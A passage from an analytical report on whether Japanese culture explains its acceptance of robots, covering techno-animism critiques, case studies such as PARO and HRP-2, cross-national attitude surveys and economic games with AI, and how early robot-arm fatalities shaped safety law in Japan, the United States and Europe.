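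In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi criticizes techno-animism more sharply, calling it "a belief about belief", something outsiders think the Japanese believe. Geraci's own article reports that factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but stopped as robots became common. If workers had believed that each robot had a spirit, the number of ceremonies should have grown with the number of robots.

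Another favourite example is a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery. The people responsible for it praised it to a visiting journalist for never forgetting an anniversary and for giving the service free. Mori dismissed the Shinto explanation in a 2017 interview, and so did Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, who builds lifelike androids.

### What engineers do with culture

Atsuo Takanishi, whose Waseda laboratory helped to develop Kiyomori, disagrees with Mori and Ishiguro. He has explained Japanese robotics by pointing to *karakuri*, comics, gratitude towards things and a distinctive Japanese use of the brain. He based the last point on disputed research, according to which Japanese listeners process the sounds of nature in the left half of the brain and Westerners in the right.

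Šabanović studied how such claims affect work inside laboratories. She spent four months in 2005 at AIST, a national research institute in Tsukuba, and visited sixteen other laboratories, where she interviewed twenty-five researchers. She did not ask about culture, but most of them brought it up. They may have done so partly because they knew she was comparing Japan with the United States and were speaking English to a foreigner. But she found the same themes in their publications and daily work. Her study concentrates on three cases.

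PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal, and care homes use it much like a visiting pet. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, showed Šabanović round his home town of Nanto in 2012 and compared PARO with the local woodcarving and paper. The factory stands on the site of an old silk mill, workers trim each robot's fur by hand, and every PARO comes with a birth certificate that gives Nanto as its birthplace. The certificate doesn't mention Tsukuba, MIT and the University of Zurich, where Shibata also worked on the project, or the companies around the world that supply parts.

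Craft still affects the product, because hand trimming gives each robot seal a slightly different appearance, which long-term users notice. Shibata told one buyer that hers would probably live for ten to twenty years. But Nanto's traditions did not require the robot to be a harp seal, an animal that lives in the North Atlantic and the Arctic.

The humanoid HRP-2 performed a folk dance, the *Aizu Bandaisan*. The official purpose was to preserve the dance, since it might one day have no human dancers. The researchers also had a practical motive. They had built the robot in two years, then spent six unsuccessfully trying out commercial uses with industry. They hoped that entertainment would be a first step towards dangerous work, and a group of rural hotels did offer to buy HRP-2 as an attraction. But the dance was too fast for the machinery, and the robot fell over in some experiments.

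The team considered basing the robot's appearance on Astro Boy, but his slim, rounded body left little room for parts, and the project's industrial partner knew how to build robots whose outer shell carries the load. The researchers also worried that people would object to making a boy work. They instead hired an artist from *Patlabor*, an animated series in which robots do construction and municipal jobs. Both options came from popular culture, but one researcher told Šabanović that the team chose between them mainly for technical reasons.

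In Šabanović's last case, *kansei* (roughly "feeling" or "sensibility") robotics, culture shaped the robot's design more deeply. Roboticists at Waseda University gave their machines a "*kokoro* function", named after a word that covers heart, mind and spirit. One Waseda professor asked why a robot should avoid an obstacle, rather than how it can, as most engineers do, and thought the answer should come from what the object meant to the robot in the light of its experience. Shigeki Sugano, who now leads the AIREC care-robot project, described a robot that could learn to heed the person who regularly maintained it and to ignore a stranger, who would be "meaningless" to it. This could be dangerous in a care home, where the stranger might be a paramedic telling the robot to let go.

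The Waseda researchers presented *kokoro* as an Asian idea that Westerners had trouble understanding. Yet Cynthia Breazeal had already built Kismet, an MIT robot that used emotional drives to govern its own behaviour. Šabanović points out that the Japanese accounts omit Kismet. This omission made the Waseda work look more distinctively Japanese than it was.

### The safety guidelines at the Aichi Expo

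The 2005 World Expo in Aichi, the centre of Japan's car industry, combined the friendly image of robots with the engineering of safety. More than 22 million people visited between March and September. About a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions, guarded the site and looked after children, effectively a large field test. The economy ministry hoped that "partner robots" for the general public would become a major industry. At the entrance to the robot pavilion, *karakuri* dolls were presented as the ancestors of the machines inside, and PARO greeted visitors to the Japan pavilion.

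The Japan Robot Association and NEDO, a government technology agency, wrote special safety guidelines for the event. Šabanović reports that the guidelines were meant to prevent mishaps that might "hinder a healthy penetration of robots into human lives". An accident would hurt someone and also make the public less willing to have robots around. With crowds of that size, even rare accidents would have added up.

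The guidelines are evidence against the view that acceptance of robots came naturally, since the organisers displayed old dolls to make robots seem familiar and still wrote rules in case that was not enough. The guidelines aren't evidence of a specifically Japanese idea of safety, though, because any industry showing a new machine to millions of people would want to avoid bad publicity.

Trying to protect public acceptance of robots can improve safety, because it gives manufacturers a reason to prevent even minor injuries. It can also discourage open discussion of what might go wrong. Šabanović thinks the talk of continuity with tradition had this effect, because the reassuring story hid people's concerns about robots.

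### Which values do the robots protect?

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues that Japanese robots and the plans for them reinforce conservative ideas about gender, family and nation. Her main example is Innovation 25, a government plan of February 2007 for life in 2025. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) describes the plan as promoting a robot-dependent household at a time when many women were putting off marriage because it left them with all the housework and less money to spend. A robot that does the washing reduces a wife's housework without requiring her husband to do more.

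According to Kureha, Robertson also found that roboticists repeatedly cut her off when she raised the subject of women's work, calling it a Western way of thinking.

Her best-known example concerns the family register, the official record of Japanese households. PARO, Astro Boy and the cartoon robot cat Doraemon have all received registrations, while foreign residents cannot have one, even if their families have lived in Japan for generations. The robots' papers are ceremonial and confer no rights that a machine could use, so the Japan Society goes too far when its review of her book describes robots with more civil rights than people. But the registrations do show who counts as a member of the family. Joi Ito also cites Astro Boy's registration as a sign of how fully Japan has accepted robots, and jokes that foreigners find it much harder to get one.

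An AIST researcher who had helped with an economy ministry plan openly linked robots to immigration, telling Šabanović that Japan needed workers but that bringing in people of other nationalities "makes people nervous". This supports the labour-supply explanation for care robots, but attitudes to foreigners also help to sustain the immigration limits that keep carers scarce. Culture may therefore matter more through attitudes to migrants than attitudes to machines.

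Robertson repeats the Shinto explanation of Japan's friendliness towards robots in several articles, and Gygi criticises her for it. Her political argument should be judged separately, because its evidence about gender and nationality is sound without that explanation.

### What survives the criticism

Kureha's most useful distinction is between believing that an object has a spirit and being kind to it. The belief seems to be more common in Japan. In two comparisons, Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish or American students to say that objects can have a soul. But surveys do not consistently find that Japanese people like robots more. The belief is also old. In a tale that dates back to the Muromachi period (1336–1573), tools gain spirits after long use, but the spirits may curse the people around them. Modern observation also gives reason to doubt that seeing a spirit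 in an object leads to kindness. In a 2016 study, children who abused a robot often regarded it as humanlike.

Rambelli (2018) points out in *Dharma Devices, Non-Hermeneutical Libraries, and Robot-Monks* that Buddhism has brought advanced techniques in building, farming and engineering to Japan since the sixth century. Temples adopted new techniques, which shows that religion was no obstacle to machines, but it does not show affection for them.

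Religion is also unnecessary to explain why factory workers accepted robots so readily. Miyanaga's *Popularity of Robots in Japan* notes that most scholars explained it by working conditions. Kureha mentions lifetime employment, under which a welder whose job went to a robot could expect another post in the same company. Unlike the religious explanation, this one predicts that Japanese workers will begin to resist robots as job security weakens, even if shrines continue to bless the machines.

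The historians have refuted the claim that an unbroken tradition produced Japan's robots, but Šabanović's cases suggest that the story of such a tradition has had several effects. It helped give PARO its hand-trimmed fur and HRP-2 its dance, and it gave the Waseda team a research programme. None of these cases connects animism with safety improvements such as a lighter arm, a lower force or a better brake. Culture appears in the robots' appearance and purpose and in how their makers justify them, while the measures against contact injuries look like ordinary engineering.

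The belief that Japan's friendliness towards robots is an old tradition also affects where people can take robots. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026) describes Robot Friendly, a scheme that has certified Japanese shops, cafés and hotels since 2020. Certified businesses display a blue sticker in the window to show that customers may bring a robot in. The people Gray interviewed in robotics and around the scheme often cited Shinto, Buddhism or Doraemon to explain their own openness to robots. Gray argues that, whether or not such beliefs are historically accurate, they deserve attention as part of what people are building. Her interviewees were enthusiasts, so their accounts are better evidence of how the scheme works than of what most people in Japan think.

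A belief in a robot's personality can affect safety more directly. Gygi retells a case from a gathering of AIBO owners, where one of the robot dogs walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through. An engineer would have suspected that the sensors had failed to detect the paper, but the owner attributed it to the dog's mischievous character. This is harmless with a small robot and a paper screen, but the owner of a heavier machine who explained a sensor fault this way might never report it.

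## Do Japanese, American and European publics see robots differently?

Opinion surveys since the early 2000s have not consistently shown that people in Japan love robots and Westerners fear them. Japanese respondents were friendlier towards robots than Americans or Europeans in some comparisons and more worried in others. The results depend a lot on whom the researchers asked and what kind of robot respondents had in mind.

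### Students and AIBO fans

The early comparisons used the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a Japanese questionnaire on which people rate 14 statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover dealing with robots directly, robots' influence on society (on children, for example), and robots that have emotions. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The researchers were surprised to find that the Japanese were significantly more worried about robots' influence on society. However, the sample of 96 people, most of them students, is too small and narrow to represent three nations.

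Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, extended the survey to 467 people in seven countries. They recruited about half the participants through universities and the rest through online forums for fans of the robot dog AIBO. The table leaves out China and Mexico.

| | Dealing with robots | Influence on society | Robots with emotions | Share from AIBO forums |
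|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 60% |
| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 63% |
| Britain | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 | 32% |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 | 38% |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese worry about robots' effect on society and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them, but the study's averages support this only weakly. Germans were significantly more negative than the Japanese about dealing with robots and about robots' influence on society. The Japanese were the most negative of the seven countries about robots with emotions, but only their difference from Germany was statistically significant, and only barely. Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots, contrary to the popular story that they fear them.

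The uneven share of forum members across the samples, shown in the table's last column, is a reason to distrust all these rankings. Forum members were clearly less negative than other people, and they made up a much larger share of the Japanese sample than of the German one. If they scored a full point lower than other people in every country (an invented figure), this difference in share alone would make Japan look 0.22 points friendlier than Germany, compared with an actual gap of 0.35 on dealing with robots.

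Other comparisons have produced conflicting results about whether Japanese or Western people view robots more favourably. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn found that British people felt more negative towards humanoids than Japanese people did (*Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*). But a review of 50 studies, cited by the philosopher Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, concluded that people in Japan and Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries such as the United States, Australia and France. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues describe "a great deal of confusion" in this literature and note that almost all of it relies on questionnaires (*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, 2022).

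### Reaction times in Indiana and Osaka

Questionnaires may overstate how comfortable Japanese people are with robots. Japanese people often hear that their country is robot-friendly, and they may repeat this to a researcher even if they would feel uneasy watching a robot turn a relative over in a hospital bed. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, therefore added a test that is harder to answer strategically.

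In an implicit association test, a computer shows silhouettes of robots and people mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. Robots share a key with the unpleasant words in one round and with the pleasant words in another. Somebody who associates robots with unpleasant things will be faster in the first. The score is the difference between the person's average times in the two rounds, divided by the spread of their times, which adjusts for people who are slow in general. A second version replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects.

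The participants were 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University, where Asada and Ishiguro built their robots. Because 95% of the Osaka group were men, comparing only the men is fairest. Osaka's men had much more experience of robots, from reading about them to building them. They also reported slightly warmer feelings toward robots, averaging 0.94 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with 0.42 for Indiana's men. Both groups preferred people to robots. In the test with pleasant and unpleasant words, their average scores were identical, and both associated people more strongly with the pleasant words.

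In the test with weapons, both Japanese and American participants associated weapons with robots more than with people, but the association was stronger among the Americans (0.23) than the Japanese (0.15). The gap between older and younger participants was wider, at 0.26 against 0.14. But when MacDorman and colleagues asked directly, both the Japanese and the Americans rated people as more threatening than robots.

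This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are afraid of robots. The test measures associations, which people can pick up from the news without sharing the opinion behind them. MacDorman and colleagues point out that more American research money has gone into defence robots, while Japanese companies and agencies have invested heavily in social ones. The result may therefore reflect what kinds of robots each country funds more than an old cultural fear.

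People who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than people who knew something (0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suspect that those who knew nothing pictured robots from films, while several researchers said they had thought of the programmable equipment in their laboratories. Two people can therefore answer the same question differently even if they would agree about any particular robot.

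If attitudes in the two countries are so similar, they can't explain why Japan installed so many robots. MacDorman and colleagues report a suggestion by Sara Kiesler, who studies how people interact with robots, that once Japan had trained many robotics engineers for its factories, those engineers created other markets for their skills. However, the similarity in attitudes was found among university staff, who are an unusual group, and engineers at Osaka may be more unusual than most.

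### Which problems do people expect?

In *General Republics’ Opinions on Robot Ethics*, Nomura let people answer in their own words, which can reveal worries that the designers of a fixed questionnaire might leave out. In January and February 2013, a survey company recruited 100 people online in each of Japan, the United States, Germany and France. Nomura asked them what they imagined on hearing "robots" and "ethics" together, what ethical problems would arise if robots became widespread, and how to solve those problems. Coders then sorted the answers into categories.

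| Number of people out of 100 | Japan | United States | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined no concrete problem | 18 | 30 | 41 | 21 |
| Thought of films, comics or other fiction | 21 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Named unemployment | 13 | 23 | 18 | 36 |
| Named crime or war | 15 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Named some other problem | 66 | 35 | 53 | 40 |
| Named no problem at all | 6 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| Proposed restricting robots | 52 | 43 | 43 | 30 |

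The last row fits the popular story least, because the Japanese were the most likely to want limits on what robots can do, where people may use them, or both. Nomura concludes that people in Japan took the ethical problems more seriously than the others did. But only people who had named a problem could propose a solution, and Japan stood out because nearly everybody there had named one. Among people who had named a problem, the share proposing restrictions was not unusually high in Japan, at 55%, compared with 58% in the United States, 59% in Germany and 38% in France.

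Nomura chose Germany and France partly because Germany lost the Second World War and France was among the victors, which might have affected how people there think about military robots. But three people in each of these countries mentioned crime or war. That makes 6 mentions among 200 German and French respondents, compared with 31 among 200 Japanese and American respondents. Military research funding could explain the American figure but hardly the Japanese one. The coders put crime and war in the same category, so it's also possible that the Americans were thinking of drones while the Japanese were thinking of burglars.

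The survey's figures on unemployment fit the lifetime employment explanation better. Only 13 Japanese respondents named unemployment, compared with 36 in France. A single survey can't confirm the link, since Germany's figure was close to Japan's even though Germany didn't have the same employment system.

With 100 people per country, chance alone can easily produce a gap of nine points, such as the one between Japan and the United States on restrictions. It is much less likely to produce the 22-point gap between Japan and France.

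Translation also makes the answers harder to compare. Nomura deliberately left "robots" and "ethics" undefined, but the Japanese word *rinri* has a more social meaning than "ethics", so the Japanese respondents may have been answering a broader question. The researchers also coded the German and French answers from English translations. Several German and French respondents wrote that "robots" and "ethics" clashed. The coders counted this as imagining no concrete problem, although some of these respondents may have meant it as a criticism.

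The coders agreed least when coding answers about solutions. They scored 0.65 on these and 0.92 on answers about unemployment, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

### A cleaning robot in the street

People asked about "robots" in general may each picture a different machine. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, avoided this by showing every participant the same picture of a cleaning robot, about a metre long and a metre high, that moves at less than walking speed. They asked participants to imagine passing it in public without having chosen to use it. After excluding 82 people who failed attention checks, they had answers from 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan.

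Germans were slightly more willing to accept such robots in their city, averaging 5.74 out of 7 compared with 5.44 in Japan. Both averages are well above the midpoint of 4, so people in both countries were mostly in favour. Japanese respondents reported more fear (2.77 compared with 2.21) and saw the robot as more of a physical threat (3.27 compared with 2.52). They also trusted it a little less, but expected to enjoy the encounter more.

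The evidence for a gap in acceptance is weak, because the difference only just passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Zeng and colleagues compared 21 averages, so about one would pass that threshold by chance. The differences in fear and perceived threat passed it easily.

Another possible explanation is response style, since people in some countries tend to avoid the ends of a scale, whatever the question. Such a group will report both lower acceptance of a popular robot and more fear of it, because both answers move towards the middle. The Japanese averages were closer to the midpoint on most questions, which fits this explanation.

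The sizes of the differences suggest that a general habit of avoiding extremes isn't the whole explanation. Acceptance was 1.74 points from the midpoint in Germany and 1.44 in Japan, about a sixth less. Perceived physical threat was 1.48 points from the midpoint in Germany and 0.73 in Japan, about half as much. Anger was almost equally far from the midpoint in both countries. Such a habit should have reduced all three by similar proportions, so the Japanese respondents probably did find the robot somewhat more threatening.

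The reason is less clear. Bartneck and colleagues had suggested that people in Japan worry more because they see more robots and know their faults. In this sample, however, the Germans reported slightly more experience with robots than the Japanese.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to work out what causes acceptance, using an algorithm that estimates the order of causes from survey answers. The algorithm uses one factor, such as trust, to predict each of the others. If the prediction errors are unrelated to trust, trust is a good candidate for an early cause. The algorithm puts the best candidate first, removes its influence from the data and repeats the process with the remaining factors.

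The resulting diagrams for both countries had an arrow from social norms (what people think others approve of) to acceptance. The German diagram also had arrows from usefulness, interest and anger, while the Japanese one had arrows from trust, surprise and fear. Zeng and colleagues infer that Germans judge a public robot more by its function, and Japanese people more by whether they trust it or feel uneasy about it.

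These arrows are much weaker evidence than the averages, because they depend on several assumptions that the survey could not test:

- The researchers told the algorithm to put acceptance last. It therefore could not discover that people who already accept a robot come to trust it, however plausible that is.
- The method assumes that causes never run in a circle and that the effects are linear. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor, such as a recent news story, influences several answers at once.
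- Zeng and colleagues ran the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of their data and kept an arrow if it appeared in more than half. An arrow that appeared in 51% of the German runs and 49% of the Japanese ones would look uniquely German.

An experiment would be more convincing. If researchers made the same robot slower or quieter for half the participants in each country and acceptance rose only in Japan, that would be some evidence that fear matters more there. Even comparing averages requires the demanding assumption that people in the two countries used the scales in roughly the same way.

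### Control over AI, or a connection with it?

Attitudes to machines also include what people want from them. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imaginary system, such as an AI that manages a home or monitors endangered species, and described their ideal version of it.

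European Americans rated the importance of controlling the AI at 4.21 out of 5, African Americans at 4.08 and Chinese participants at 3.72. Chinese participants rated the importance of having a connection with it highest, at 3.81, followed by African Americans at 3.13 and European Americans at 2.61. Ge and colleagues attribute this to people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings wanting to control them, while people who see themselves as part of their surroundings are more willing to be influenced by them.

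The differences were largest when participants had to choose between two descriptions. About 76% of Chinese participants wanted the AI to have autonomy, compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans. About 82% of Chinese participants wanted it to have feelings, compared with 24% of European Americans. About half of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms.

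The result on control is the most relevant to safety but also the weakest. Group membership accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people valued control, compared with 33% of the variation in their choices between descriptions. Chinese participants still considered control important. They were also younger and more often male than the European Americans, but the differences in their answers remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The researchers think that designers who focus on control are following one cultural model among several, which is also relevant to proposals for other models of alignment.

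Ge and colleagues begin their article with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which an android reads poems to a dying woman, but they surveyed nobody in Japan or Europe, so their results don't measure public attitudes in either place. The gap between African Americans and European Americans also shows how much "the American view" depends on which Americans a researcher asks.

### Taking advantage of a machine

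All these studies only asked people to describe their attitudes. Economic games let researchers see how people treat a machine when they can make money at its expense. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. Some played with another person and others with an AI that had no body or face.

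One of the games tests whether people repay trust. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The points are worth real money, so the second player earns more by betraying a partner who has already taken a risk.

American second players reciprocated a human partner's trust 75% of the time but an AI's only 34% of the time. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%. The gap was therefore 41 percentage points in the United States and 10 in Japan. Players who had cheated the AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Differences in how the two groups use rating scales are unlikely to explain the difference in guilt, because the Japanese players readily used the ends of the scale when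 both partners had cooperated.

Karpus and colleagues overstate their finding when they describe this exploitation of machines as absent in Japan in their summary. They calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a penalty as small as the one they observed there. The evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States is stronger, but it comes mainly from the second players in this game.

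The other game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Each earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Among Japanese participants, 42% cooperated with the AI and 41% with a person, compared with 36% and 49% of American participants. Karpus and colleagues could not rule out that this difference between the countries was due to chance.

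de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, had already found no such difference in a larger experiment. They had 477 people in Japan and 468 in the United States play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants thought they were facing a person or a machine, but a computer script made all the moves. On the screen they saw a face that looked typical of Japan or of the United States.

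When a partner's face looked foreign, participants cooperated with partners presented as people 41% of the time and with machines 34% of the time. This bias against machines disappeared when the face looked like one from the participant's own country. It also disappeared when a foreign-looking machine smiled after both sides had cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the participant. None of these effects differed significantly between Japan and the United States.

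The two experiments' findings are compatible. In a single round of the trust game, a player can cheat without consequences, so the decision depends largely on whether cheating a machine feels wrong. Over 20 rounds, a partner can retaliate, which gives people in any country a reason to cooperate. The faces may have mattered too, since a smile and a familiar appearance make a machine seem more like a person.

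Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to believe that machines have feelings, or may care more about their reputation even when dealing only with a machine. They may also be more likely to imagine a person who profits from the AI's winnings. The experiment did not test any of these ideas, and animism is only one possible source of the belief that machines have feelings. Whatever the reason, the difference could affect road safety. If drivers routinely cut in front of driverless cars because the cars always give way, introducing driverless cars could be slower and riskier.

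### Which differences survive?

Japanese respondents seem readier to expect problems from robots. Nomura found this in 2013 using open questions, and in 2026 Zeng and colleagues found more fear and perceived threat among Japanese respondents using fixed scales and a specific machine. Americans, at least in a single encounter, seem readier than the Japanese to take advantage of an AI that has trusted them. Neither result supports the idea that the Japanese generally love robots or that Westerners generally fear them. Japan and Germany even swapped places between the AIBO survey and the one about the cleaning robot.

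People can also care about a robot and still be wary of it, though the popular story treats love and fear as opposite ends of one scale. A person may feel guilty about cheating a machine and still not want a metre-wide one coming down the pavement, while someone else may find the same machine useful and harmless but feel no guilt about cheating it.

Europeans also have no single attitude to compare with Japan's. In Nomura's survey, twice as many people in France as in Germany named unemployment, and fewer people in France wanted restrictions.

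The surveys include almost no very old people, whose views are among those that matter most. Zeng and colleagues had five participants aged 75 or over in each country, and Nomura recruited nobody aged 70 or over. Both surveys reached only people who answer questionnaires online. They can't show how a frail 85-year-old woman in Osaka or Hamburg would feel about a robot lifting her out of bed, and her opinion might well change once she had tried it.

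Judging by the surveys, if public fear of robots made a country's safety rules strict, Japan would have at least as much reason as Germany or the United States to adopt strict ones.

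## Why did factory robot accidents lead to different safety rules?

Robert Williams died at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979, and Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, in July 1981. Both men had entered a machine's working area to deal with a fault, and the machine caught them from behind. A US jury ordered the manufacturer of the machine that killed Williams to pay $10 million, while Japan's labour ministry wrote new safety rules for employers. European law later put the main duty on manufacturers, and Japan then adopted much of the European method.

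### Two deaths in the path of a machine

Williams worked with a storage system that a division of Litton Systems had designed and built for Ford. Robotic vehicles moved parts between its shelves. He entered the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). Popular accounts differ. The Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker* says a robot's arm hit him in the head while he was fetching a part, and gives the date as 25 January instead of the court's 26 January. The court record is the better source, and the machine it describes is more like a driverless cart than a factory robot arm.

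Williams's widow sued Litton for designing the system negligently and failing to warn of its dangers. The jury found Litton liable for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, the unwritten promise that a product is fit for its purpose. Litton later settled for less than the $10 million, without admitting fault.

Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its employees and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout, which disables the machinery, was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim. Writing for the court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) explained that workers' compensation law protects employers from lawsuits over workplace injuries, and that Litton could not avoid this protection by inferring a promise Ford had never expressly made. A written promise by Ford to cover Litton's losses would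 have counted. A manufacturer could therefore protect itself either by building a safer machine or by getting its customers to agree in writing to cover its losses, but such an agreement would not protect workers.

The fullest account of the Japanese response is *産業用ロボットの特別規制について* ("On the special regulation of industrial robots") by Kazuyuki Fujimori, a former head of a safety training centre in Tokyo. It describes what specialists call the "Urada case", though it does not name Kawasaki or Akashi. A worker was inspecting and servicing equipment next to a robot after something had gone wrong. The robot's arm pressed against his back, and he died of ruptured organs.

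Fujimori treats this as an example of a common type of accident. A robot stops because a condition isn't met, for instance because a part is missing. A worker goes in and fixes the problem, which meets the condition, so the robot carries on with its program. Nothing is wrong with the robot when it hits him, so making it more reliable would only help by giving people fewer reasons to go in.

### Did Urada's death cause the Japanese rules?

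The ministry added a section on industrial robots to its workplace safety ordinance in June 1983. Fujimori links this directly to the Urada case, writing that no such rules existed before it and that the general rules on machines could not prevent further accidents of that kind. But he was writing roughly four decades later, and sources from the time give a broader explanation.

Engineers at the ministry's own safety research institute published *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) six months before the ordinance. It describes an accident that closely resembles Urada's. A worker saw a badly machined part on a conveyor, climbed up while the loading robot stood still, and lifted the part with both hands. A position-sensing switch probably then set off the arm, which pinned his back against the conveyor. The study gives no name and treats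 the case as one of several.

Kawaguchi and colleagues were more concerned about how often people had to approach robots. Japan already had more than 90,000 of them, and each failure could bring someone within reach of a robot's arm. In a 1981 trade magazine survey, 29% of the reported average times between failures were under 100 hours, or about twelve eight-hour shifts, and 75% were under 1,000 hours.

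The engineers also looked at a Swedish survey that had counted 15 accidents in 30 months among about 270 robots. The Swedes concluded that accidents were rare. The Japanese engineers calculated that this was one accident a year for every 45 robots, slightly higher than the rate of one for every 50 among power presses, the most dangerous machines in Japan. They saw this as a warning, although they admitted that conditions in the two countries differed.

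In July 1982 the labour ministry ran its own survey of 190 cases and found six robot accidents from 1981, including Urada's. The arm had hit somebody in five of them. *Labor Law*, a legal review of 1983 by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, attributes the new rules to the spread of robots and a growing number of accidents. It calls the measures belated and doesn't mention Urada. His death probably drew officials' attention to the problem, but the evidence doesn't show that they wouldn't have acted without it.

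### Japan: duties for the employer

The ordinance set rules for each situation that brought people near a robot. Workers often had to stand within reach of a robot's arm, with the power on, to teach it a movement. For this job, employers had to set procedures, speeds and signals, make sure that the workers or a supervisor could stop the robot at once, and keep everyone else away from the controls. While the robot ran automatically, employers had to put up a fence or take other measures to prevent contact. For repairs, they had to stop the robot and lock or label its switch, or take much the same precautions as for teaching. They also had to give special training to anyone who taught or inspected robots.

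None of these duties fell on the company that built the robot. *From 'Safety by Care' to 'Safety by Design'* (Mikami and Kabe, 2007) argues that this was typical of Japan. The government wrote technical rules, inspected workplaces and ran the insurance that compensated injured workers, which left companies little to do except follow the rules and train their staff to be careful. The paper calls this approach "safety by care", which means preventing accidents mainly through trained, attentive workers who follow rules. It contrasts this with "safety by design", which prevents accidents mainly by removing hazards when the machine is designed.

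They concede that safety by care worked fairly well for many years because Japanese factories had skilled and disciplined workers, but they criticise what happened after an accident. The public tended to focus on whether somebody had broken a rule and who was to blame, and not always on the real cause. Government inspectors and the police seldom disclosed the data they had gathered. Many companies left safety to the labour relations office, whose staff could organise training but not redesign a production line.

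Mikami and Kabe attribute much of the difference in safety rules to the type of law used. An international convention of 1963 required countries to prevent the sale of machines with unguarded dangerous parts. Japan prepared to ratify it by banning the use of such machines at work. According to Mikami and Kabe, Japan could not ban their sale, because a labour law can only bind employers.

According to Fujimori, Japan's labour law requires permission to manufacture boilers and cranes, and it restricts the sale or loan of some other machines that lack safety devices. The government could have applied either rule to robots, but it didn't. Robot makers were subject only to a general clause asking designers and manufacturers to "endeavour" to prevent accidents. Kawaguchi and colleagues had given a practical reason for leaving safety largely to users: factories combined robots with other equipment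 in so many ways that the maker alone could not make them safe.

### The United States: voluntary standards and lawsuits

American officials responded to robot accidents mostly with advice. In July 1984 a robot killed a 34-year-old die-casting operator by pinning him against a steel safety pole. He had probably entered the robot's work area to clear scrap metal from the floor. He died despite having fifteen years' experience and having finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, according to *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace safety.

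The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace rules, issued guidelines on robots in 1987, according to EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018). OSHA's manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, lists general rules that apply to robots, such as the duty to lock off a machine's power before servicing it. For requirements specific to robots, it refers to voluntary industry standards, above all ANSI/RIA R15.06.

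In the United States, a company that follows a voluntary safety standard can still lose in court. *Social Controls for Reducing Risk* (Main, 2008) explains that Americans tend to treat a standard as a minimum, so after an injury a jury may decide that a sensible manufacturer would have done more. Main thinks that fear of such verdicts makes voluntary standards effective, and that Europe depends on regulation because its courts are less aggressive.

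Main runs a safety engineering firm and chaired a committee for one of the American machine-tool documents that he recommends. His evidence that regulation can backfire is thin. A manager at the tractor maker Deere told him that injuries there rose in the 1970s, when the company concentrated on complying with new OSHA rules, and fell after it turned back to preventing accidents. This is one manager's recollection of one company, and other things may have changed there in the same years.

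He also argues against Michael Baram, a legal scholar at Boston University, who doubted that lawsuits lead to safer designs. Baram thought liability makes companies think about limiting their losses, which a warning label may do more cheaply than a new design. Litton's behaviour partly fits this view, since the company spent years trying to make Ford pay, but the judgments don't show whether Litton also improved its machines.

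In a later Michigan case, a robot killed Wanda Holbrook while she was inspecting machinery at another plant, and her widower sued the companies that had made and installed the equipment. Khoury reports in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* that the widower argued the robot should never have been able to reach the place where she was working.

### Europe: duties for the manufacturer

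The European Community adopted its Machinery Directive in 1989, mainly so that machines could be sold across borders without meeting different rules in each country, and not in response to either death. The 2006 version still applies until the new machinery regulation replaces it in January 2027.

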